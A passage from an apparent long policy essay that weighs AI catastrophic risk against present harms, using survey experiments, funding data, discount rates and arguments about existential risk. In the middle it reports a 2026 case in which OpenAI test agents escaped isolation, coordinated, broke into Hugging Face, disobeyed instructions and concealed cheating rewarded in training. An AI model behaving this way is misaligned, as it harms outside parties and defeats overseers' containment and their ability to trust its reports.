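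Swoboda and colleagues find the causal links weak. Investment in generative AI soared in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that, and may also explain the growth in existential worry. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates without warning that their products threatened humanity's existence. The researchers concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so they aren't neutral, but they are right to distinguish what the warnings caused from what happened alongside them.

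### What the survey experiments found

The most direct test concerns public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

Some participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a few opening lines. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different subjects in the same tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If the distraction claim is right,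 people who have just read about existential risks should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
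|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
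| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As intended, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Of the seven results for immediate harms, six are increases, though only one of those is statistically significant. The other is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. It did not recur in June. The unadjusted June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But all the June participants were American, while half of the May participants were British, so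 nobody has repeated the test in Britain.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Five headlines did not come close to reversing this. Years of coverage might do more, though, and people using a rating scale can say they are very worried about everything at once. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the experiments to show that the distraction claim is simply untrue.

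The experiments could not settle what institutions do. A voter may stay as worried about deepfakes as before while her representative's committee replaces a hearing on deepfakes with one on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Following the money and the bills

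In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for this kind of institutional displacement. Warnings of extinction had become common that spring, so he asked whether present harms had since lost ground in policy, internet searches, social media followings and funding. He also considered whether climate change had crowded out other environmental causes.

For the most part, he found no loss to work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the dangers of advanced models. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of AI ethics work, made major grants that year to organisations including the Algorithmic Justice League, and ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for efforts on present harms. Well-known critics of the industry gained followers at least as fast as before.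 The main evidence on the other side was the British government's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

Grunewald also modelled Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He called this weak evidence, because causes outside the model could have affected both kinds of search.

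The more serious problem is that almost everything to do with AI was growing in 2023. Present-harms groups may have received more money than the year before, but less than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some of the grants may also predate the warnings, and foundations often take months to change their priorities. Grunewald acknowledges these problems and says he is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his findings, so their conclusion adds little independent support.

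Some later events fit his conclusion. In 2024 California's legislature found time to pass both several bills on deepfakes, which the governor signed, and one on catastrophic risk, which he vetoed. When President Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended its provisions on bias as well as those on dangerous models, so both kinds of work lost to people who wanted fewer rules, and neither gained from the other's loss.

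There is less evidence about whether the two kinds of work compete for skilled staff. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. This suggests there were few extinction researchers to reassign. But the review excludes work that companies and institutes publish without peer review, and the field has changed a good deal since 2023. Kasirzadeh nevertheless thinks a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's systems, so talk of extinction may compete with their work for attention even where the research does not compete for staff.

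No one has yet shown whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces work on present harms in legislative time and grants. A better test would follow particular committees and funders for several years and record what they dropped when they took up catastrophic risk. Until someone does this, a planner can reasonably doubt any large claim about displacement across society, and should look instead at the budget or agenda under discussion.

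### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Part of the apparent competition comes from sorting everything into two piles. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use these labels for four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the work concerns today's AI or much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
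- **Certainty:** whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether the work covers harms of every size or gives priority to the very largest.

How soon an AI capability arrives and how long its impact lasts are both matters of degree, and one can be near-term while the other is long-term. For example, an algorithm that treats people unfairly today may entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases because neither the near-term nor the long-term camp sees them as its concern. They also think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" make people misread each other. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's case for existential risk with a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

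With longer timelines, advanced AI systems and their effects are expected later. A takeover would be just as extreme, and the evidence for it just as speculative, so priorities based on how extreme or how certain a harm is need not change.

Experts asked about specific risks do not divide clearly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked an international panel to pick the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8 per cent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 per cent and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the leading concern had only about twice the support expected by chance. That concern is also hard to classify as either a present harm or a distant catastrophe, because cyberattacks are happening now and could become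 catastrophic.

### Present harms that make a catastrophe likelier

Some present harms may contribute to a later disaster. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that would not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The usual example is war between great powers. It might kill millions without ending civilisation, but it could push governments into building and using worse weapons.

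They argue that existing AI could work in a similar way by changing who holds power. If two countries believe they are in an AI race, they may cooperate less on other dangers and cut corners on safety. A technology company may also grow too strong for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance also gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

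None of these routes needs AGI, so money spent on them now could reduce catastrophic risk whatever the timelines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a hypothesis about causes but do not estimate the size of the effects, and they deliberately leave out the ways AI might reduce existential risk. Not every present harm has such a route. Sexual imagery made without consent seriously injures its victims, and that is reason enough to prevent it, but it is hard to see how doing so would make a takeover much less likely.

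Swoboda and colleagues also examine the more ambitious argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice. If so, ordinary work against these failings would make special work on extinction unnecessary. They reply that someone has to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Otherwise "human failings" covers almost every accident technology has ever caused, which makes it too broad a category to guide funding.

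The two categories overlapped more literally in 2026, when AI agents under test got into real computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes how hundreds of them coordinated to pursue a goal set by a test. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* adds that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

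This was a present harm, because a real company suffered a break-in. It is also evidence about later danger, since the agents disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating, and both would matter far more in a system that people could not easily stop.

Breakthrough Journal takes a calmer view, finding no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It says training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating, the test gave them impossible tasks and poor containment, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards it uses in its products. It compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits.

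That explanation is plausible but not very comforting, because it means training can reward undetected cheating. If developers cannot reliably detect such cheating now, they may find it harder with more capable models. The break-in is still poor evidence that AI could overpower humanity, but it shows that containment failed at a leading company, which is worth fixing on either view.

### Sorting the measures

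A planner can make the trade-off smaller by sorting specific measures by their effects. Some reduce both present harms and the risk of distant catastrophe, so the planner has to choose between the two aims only for the rest.

| Aim | Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Incident reporting | Finds frauds and failures that recur across companies | Gives early warning of systems escaping control |
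| Both | Outside testing | Checks products for harmful behaviour | Checks new models for dangerous abilities |
| Both | Security | Protects users and their data | Makes powerful models harder to steal and agents harder to lose |
| Mainly present harms | Discrimination audits | Find unequal treatment in hiring or lending | Little |
| Mainly present harms | Bans on non-consensual imagery | Deter abuse and give victims a remedy | Little |
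| Mainly catastrophe | Treaty verification | Little | Lets countries check that rivals are keeping to agreed limits |

People who disagree about timelines already support many of the measures that address both present harms and distant catastrophe. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists independent audits, whistleblower protection and faster public disclosure of safety incidents among the measures both sides support. One side thinks that strong AGI, able to do virtually everything people can, will more likely than not arrive within a decade. The other expects people to keep outperforming the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

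Whether a measure serves both aims depends on its details. A reporting law that covers only deaths and very large losses would miss most discrimination, and a testing body could spend all its time on biological weapons. A body that tests for both kinds of harm still has to divide its testers' hours between them, so the two aims may compete there too.

A shared measure can also serve neither aim well. Suppose a planner values the two aims equally, and a specialised measure achieves one unit of good for its own aim and none for the other. A shared measure that costs the same is better if it achieves 0.6 units for each aim, a total of 1.2. If it achieves only 0.4 for each, the total is 0.8, and the planner would do better to buy specialised measures and accept the trade-off between the aims.

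### Resilience without the extinction warnings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, made a different version of the distraction claim in October 2026. They agree that governments invest far too little in protection against catastrophe. In 2019, an international report warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Governments did not prepare, and even after Covid they paid for only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because hardly anyone in the field models a failure that spreads across the whole internet.

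They see AI as amplifying such existing dangers, and they want more spent on society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. They consider the warnings of extinction sincere but wrong, and counterproductive to AI safety. They point out that the summer's break-ins by AI agents received a small fraction of the coverage given in September to Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, when he resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In their view, talk of extinction competes with better-grounded work on catastrophe as well as with work on bias or fraud.

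The coverage is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the break-ins drew so little interest because hacks are in the news every day, these did no known harm to ordinary people, and only about half a per cent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. If so, the break-ins would probably have had little coverage even if Coxon had kept his job. The history of pandemic planning also weakens their argument, since decades of sober, well-supported warnings produced very little preparation, and quieter language about AI might do no better.

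Whether the warnings are wrong and whether they backfire are separate questions. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. This is good evidence that the fear is not a marketing invention. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability, so the survey is not good evidence that the 10 per cent figure is right, and even sincere warnings can distract people from present harms.

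In practice, the two sides disagree more about what resilience can achieve than about whether it is worthwhile. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that alignment is unsolved and deserves investment, but they expect other ways of controlling AI to provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If that prediction is right, money spent on resilience cannot replace money spent on alignment.

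## How much less a later catastrophe counts

When the two kinds of work do compete, a planner who now expects transformative AI in 2045 rather than 2035 has to decide whether the delay itself makes a catastrophe matter less. This is a separate question from the lower chance of a catastrophe in the next few years. Economists deal with delay by using a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit or loss counts for less than the same one today. At a constant rate *r*, a loss *t* years away has the weight

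e^(−*rt*),

where e is about 2.718. A ten-year delay therefore multiplies the weight of a loss by about 0.90 at 1 per cent a year, 0.74 at 3 per cent and 0.61 at 5 per cent.

There are four different reasons for giving a later loss less weight. Some people think it matters less simply because it is later, which economists call *pure time preference*. People may be richer by then, so losing a given sum would hurt them less. Something else, such as a nuclear war, may happen first and make efforts to prevent the loss pointless. And what anyone does now may have little effect on events so far off.

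### Wealth and the Ramsey rule

The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, combines pure time preference with growing wealth:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate on consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. δ (delta) is the yearly rate of pure time preference, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the good that another pound does them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

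The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes a thought experiment for choosing η, in which £100 is taken from someone who lives on £50,000 a year and what is left, after some waste, goes to someone who lives on £20,000. Anyone who thinks the transfer is worthwhile until the waste reaches £60 is using an η of 1. Economists who accept the formula disagree about such judgements and so use very different discount rates. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used 1.4 per cent (0.1 + 1 × 1.3), while William Nordhaus used 5 per cent (1 + 2 × 2). Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to this difference.

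The growth term, η*g*, makes sense for money but not for lives. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people will be about 22 per cent richer in ten years, and with η at 1 an extra pound will do them about 18 per cent less good. But they will lose no less by dying. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which tells British officials how to compare costs and benefits over time, leaves out the growth term for health and lives. Its standard rate of 3.5 per cent consists of 0.5 for pure time preference, 1 for catastrophic risk and 2 for growing wealth, so the rate for lives is 1.5 per cent. Over ten years, the weight falls to 0.71 for money but only to 0.86 for lives.

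*Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury (Freeman and Groom, 2026), recommends instead that officials convert health effects into money and then apply the standard rate. The value of health would rise as people grew richer, and if it rose by about 2 per cent a year, the result would be much the same as now. It would be a mistake to apply the standard rate while holding the value of a life fixed.

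The growth term also assumes that people will be richer. A catastrophe might leave the survivors much poorer, and help is worth more to people who have less. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a discount rate of 3 per cent for ordinary projects but 1.5 per cent for those that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. Preventing an AI catastrophe seems to belong in the same group. The Treasury was free to reject these recommendations.

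### Whether a later death matters less

The usual objection to pure time preference, which the philosopher Derek Parfit did much to make famous, is that when people suffer is no better a reason to care less about them than where they suffer. In Greaves's example, curing a headache does the same good in any year. Even small discount rates also produce strange results over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, one death today counts for as much as about 150 deaths in 500 years. At 5 per cent, it counts for as much as 72 billion, nine times the world's present population.

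Greaves sets out a further difficulty. If the discount applies to the past as well as the future, deaths long ago were worse than deaths now, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their decisions. In 2030, a planner who discounts deaths at 3 per cent a year would rather prevent 100 deaths that year than 130 deaths in 2040, because she counts the later deaths as about 96 (130 × 0.74). Looking back in 2040, she would count all the deaths equally and wish she had prevented the 130, although she had learned nothing new.

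The economist Kenneth Arrow probably gave the best defence of a positive rate. He calculated that, under fairly plausible assumptions, a rate of zero would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations, who would be richer. Arrow thought morality permits people to favour themselves to some extent, as it permits them to favour their families. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen replied that this confuses what is good with what people must do. Someone can believe that a death in 2100 is as bad as a death today and still deny that anyone must give up two-thirds of their income to prevent it.

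Arrow has a point about open-ended saving, but it is a weak argument against preparing for an AI catastrophe in 2045. Most of the people such a catastrophe would kill are already alive, so favouring one's own generation is no reason to neglect them. Being richer by then would also do little to make up for their deaths.

Other defenders say that a government should discount because its citizens do. The Treasury's guidance gives 0 to 1 per cent a year as the plausible range for pure time preference and uses 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a ten-year delay reduces the weight of a loss by only about 5 per cent, so a planner considering such a delay hardly needs to settle whether this discounting is justified.

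### When nobody knows the right rate

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that people who are unsure of the right discount rate should average the weights that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves. Suppose that 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right. After ten years the two weights are 0.90 and 0.61, and their average of 0.76 is equivalent to a single rate of 2.8 per cent. After 100 years the weights are 0.37 and 0.007, and their average of 0.19 is equivalent to a rate of 1.7 per cent. After 300 years the equivalent rate is 1.2 per cent. It moves closer to the lowest possible rate as the period lengthens because the weight at 5 per cent falls almost to zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 per cent case.

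Greaves reports a serious challenge to this argument. Weitzman averaged a project's possible values as measured today. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging its possible values as measured at the future date gives the opposite result, an effective discount rate that rises towards the highest candidate rate. Greaves thinks neither method is correct in general and that one should start from the expected effect on people's welfare.

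Weitzman's conclusion has nonetheless influenced official practice more than Gollier's. The Treasury's standard rate falls from 3.5 per cent to 3 per cent after 30 years and 2.5 per cent after 75, on the grounds that the inputs to the formula are uncertain. This makes little difference to a ten-year delay, where averaging the weights gives a weight of 0.76 and averaging the rates gives 0.74. It matters much more when the losses include people born centuries from now.

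### Other disasters and doubtful influence

One percentage point of the Treasury's discount rate is an allowance for catastrophic risk, including natural disasters unconnected with the project. If that whole point were the yearly chance of complete collapse, society would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting another century. Freeman and Groom think the figure overstates the risk of such a collapse.

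Even people who are pessimistic about humanity's prospects usually give lower figures. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses 20 per cent a century to represent a pessimistic view. At that rate, about 0.2 per cent a year, a loss that comes ten years later counts only about 2 per cent less. Strictly, the planner should also leave AI out of this figure, because the risk of the catastrophe she is trying to prevent cannot be a reason to give less weight to preventing it.

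Uncertainty about whether present work will still be useful can reduce its expected value more than discounting does. If a project has only a 60 per cent chance of still being useful when transformative AI arrives, its expected value falls by 40 per cent, whereas an annual discount rate of 3 per cent lowers it by only 26 per cent over ten years. This chance varies between projects. A technique for controlling today's models may be obsolete in three years, while a law that requires companies to report accidents might last for decades.

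A single discount rate cannot capture these differences. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials account for obsolescence in a project's estimated benefits rather than in the discount rate. Tarsney, in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?*, goes further and argues that in climate policy a discount rate is at best a poor substitute for the ethical considerations behind it. The same could be said of AI, because poor foresight is a reason to delay some kinds of research but not others.

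### What a ten-year delay can reverse

Discounting lowers the priority of preventing a later catastrophe, but whether this changes a decision depends on how far apart the options were to begin with. Suppose a grant would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent 8,000 deaths on average. If the danger is then expected ten years later and the planner discounts at 3 per cent a year, the benefit falls to the equivalent of preventing about 5,900 deaths today. A programme against present harms that saved 7,000 lives would be the worse choice before the delay and the better one after it. A programme that saved 1,000 lives would be the worse choice in both cases.

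The table shows how long a delay would have to be to cancel a larger advantage.

| Discount rate | Weight after ten years | Delay that cancels a tenfold advantage | Delay that cancels a hundredfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.90 | 230 years | 461 years |
| 3 per cent | 0.74 | 77 years | 154 years |
| 5 per cent | 0.61 | 46 years | 92 years |

No recent change in AI timelines is nearly as long as these delays. Moderate discounting can decide which harm takes priority when the stakes are similar, but it cannot by itself reverse the priority when one harm is much larger.

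### Which people count

The figure of 8,000 deaths covers only people alive now. Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people are born every year for the next 100,000 years. That is ten trillion people, or 1,250 times the present population. Including them raises the expected benefit of the grant from 8,000 lives to about ten million. By comparison, switching between discount rates of 1 and 5 per cent changes the weight given to a catastrophe ten years later by a factor of only 1.5. Two planners who agree about timelines and discounting could therefore still differ a thousandfold in their estimates of the grant's benefit if only one of them counts future generations.

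The rate matters a great deal if the planner also applies it to future people's lives. At 1 per cent a year, the ten trillion people in the example count as ten billion, and at 0.1 per cent they count as 100 billion. Choosing a rate of pure time preference therefore mostly means deciding how much distant generations count, and has little to do with whether AI arrives in 2035 or 2045.

Many people deny that never being born is a loss to anyone, and they can reasonably estimate the stakes at close to eight billion lives. For them, a later catastrophe also counts less because some of the people now alive will have died of other causes before it happens, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose.

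### If the danger continues

Even someone who counts every future generation may be overestimating the stakes. Thorstad argues that the more dangerous the world is, the less it is worth to prevent any one catastrophe, because another will probably come along later. The argument begins with a simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *q*. The expected value of the future is then

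*v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The future is worth four centuries of human life if *q* is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand centuries if *q* is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting the risk in later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fq*. If it survives, the value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*q*. The expected gain is therefore

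*fq* × *v*/*q* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor.

Later centuries could be better or more populous than this one, so Thorstad tries a version in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50 centuries like the present one if the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only half a century if the risk is 20 per cent. In the original model, at a risk of 20 per cent, even a measure that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

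The most promising reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the risk may become very low for a very long time, so surviving this century would be worth far more. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent a century while the danger lasts.

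| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will be over after the weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens, and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

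He doubts that humanity's period of high risk will end soon. Sagan and Ord hope that people will become wiser, but they do not explain how this would reduce the risk so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids but would do little to protect it from a misaligned superintelligence.

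Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. That possibility matters most here. A superintelligence that worked as intended might guard humanity against other disasters, in which case building it could be the last great danger. This hope is speculative, but it can affect the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose a planner gives a 10 per cent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent, and otherwise expects the danger to last for 50 centuries. On Thorstad's figures, she should value the one-tenth cut at about 1.7 centuries (0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is 17 times its value if the danger is certain to last 50 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the hopeful case, much as nearly all of Weitzman's average comes from the lowest rate.

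Prevention still has value under Thorstad's argument, because a tenth of a century of human life is an enormous amount. He also accepts that some efforts may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. He has a strong case against anyone who believes both that the danger will remain high and that preventing one catastrophe has astronomical value.

### Small chances of enormous losses

If an unlikely good outcome can dominate the calculation, perhaps an unlikely catastrophe can too. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price accepts part of this conclusion in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could cause seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* to fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a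 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the true figure at about 1 in 100.

An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, so Price borrows a much stricter standard from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It is crude partly because AI has nothing equivalent to a flight. A risk of one in ten million for each new model would add up to a quite different total from the same risk each year.

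The obvious objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens an enormous disaster if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if tiny probabilities count in full, he can always threaten a disaster large enough to outweigh your doubts. Anyone willing to invent a large enough threat could then control your decisions.

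Limiting the stakes removes most of the difficulty. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, which is enough to justify serious precautions, though other urgent needs can still outweigh it. A one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to less than a hundredth of a death, which is too little to worry about. If the stakes have no limit, the difficulty remains, because anyone can make up for a smaller probability by imagining a longer or more crowded future. A planner who counts future generations therefore needs either a way to limit the total, such as Thorstad's allowance for continuing danger, or a rule for ignoring extremely small probabilities.

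Price answers that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is fair, since more than half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least 10 per cent. But a planner pays to reduce the risk, and a single grant might reduce even a large risk by only a minute amount. Thorstad points out that lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. Price gives a good reason to take the danger seriously and to fund research on it, but he does not show that any particular project deserves the money. The risk from pandemics is also far from tiny, so his argument does not justify putting AI ahead of them.

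Longer timelines raise that threshold only slightly. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a ten-year delay would raise it from one in ten million to about one in six million, and few people's estimates of the risk from AI fall between those two figures.

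## Comparing what extra money and labour achieve

A planner who accepts that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves some money still has to decide where to spend the next million dollars. A common method, popularised by the effective altruism movement, compares problems on three counts. *Scale* is how much good solving the whole problem would do. *Tractability* is how much of the problem would be solved if the resources devoted to it rose by a given proportion. *Neglectedness* is how little money and labour the problem already receives. The less it receives, the larger the proportional increase from another million dollars.

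The good that extra money does depends on a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness, multiplied together. Suppose that solving a problem would save 10,000 lives, that a 10 per cent rise in spending would solve 1 per cent of it, and that people already spend $50 million a year on it. An extra $5 million is then a 10 per cent rise and saves about 100 lives. If current spending were $500 million, the same $5 million would be a 1 per cent rise and would save about ten.

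This calculation concerns the marginal value of money, which is what the next unit achieves. The average can be a poor guide to it. A fraud hotline that has cost $10 million and prevented $100 million of losses has prevented an average of $10 of losses per dollar. But if it already answers every call, spending another $1 million on staff will prevent almost no further losses.

### The best case for present harms

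Funders can talk to the victims of present harms. People who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam can explain what convinced them and what might have stopped the payment. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has to guess how it would happen, and a wrong guess may waste the whole grant.

Funders of work on present harms also learn of their mistakes sooner. Suppose a funder gives $1 million each to nine anti-fraud programmes, and three of them work. If she can tell which three within a year, she can spend the next $9 million on those and get up to three times as much for her money. Someone who funds nine lines of alignment research may not learn which three helped until a dangerous system exists, and so may keep paying for all nine. A threefold gain is larger than the effect of a ten-year delay at any discount rate economists usually debate. The difference is smaller for alignment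 research that people can test on today's models.

The best evidence is a measured result, such as the fall in error rates after a 2018 audit of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In that audit, Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru found that IBM's program misclassified 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, IBM's rate had fallen to 17 per cent, and Microsoft's had fallen from 21 per cent to under 2. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent. The comparison suggests that publicity caused much of the improvement, although the companies were not a random sample, and fewer errors in a test do not show how many people avoided harm.

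That result is eight years old and concerns one kind of software. Anyone who wants a larger share of a 2026 budget for present harms should produce similar measurements from 2025 or 2026, for programmes such as those against AI fraud or non-consensual imagery. Until a planner sees such figures for the programme she is considering, she should treat measurability as a potential advantage and ask that part of the grant fund measurement.

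The last argument for present harms is about duty. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring program has a claim against the employer who used it, and perhaps against the government that allowed it. That claim holds even if the money would do more good elsewhere, just as a debtor may not keep what he owes in order to give it to charity. But the duty falls on whoever caused or permitted the harm, so it is stronger for an AI company or a legislature than for a foundation that did neither. Companies that build dangerous systems may owe something to the people they are putting at risk now, before anyone has been hurt, so duty can also be a reason to prevent future harms.

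### Counting the staff and the money

People who work on AI safety have estimated the size of their field several times, but funding has grown so fast that a figure from 2024 is now badly misleading.

| What the count covers | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI safety organisations, September 2025 | About 1,100 full-time equivalents: 620 technical, 490 other | Research groups, policy institutes, campaigners, some government offices and rough guesses for company teams |
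| Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, March 2026 | 373 | Work on alignment, security and harm to users, including temporary fellows and people paid for finding bugs |
| Grants from the main safety funders, 2025 | About $570 million | Philanthropic giving, with some money from outside AI safety |
| Expected grants from the main safety funders, 2026 | About $1.85 billion | The same, plus several new funders |

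The first staff count includes some people it shouldn't and misses others. It includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on present harms, and it counts one research group twice. But it leaves out many academics and Chinese research groups. This omission may be large, because in a set of 954 AI safety papers from 2026, only 150 had backing from a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

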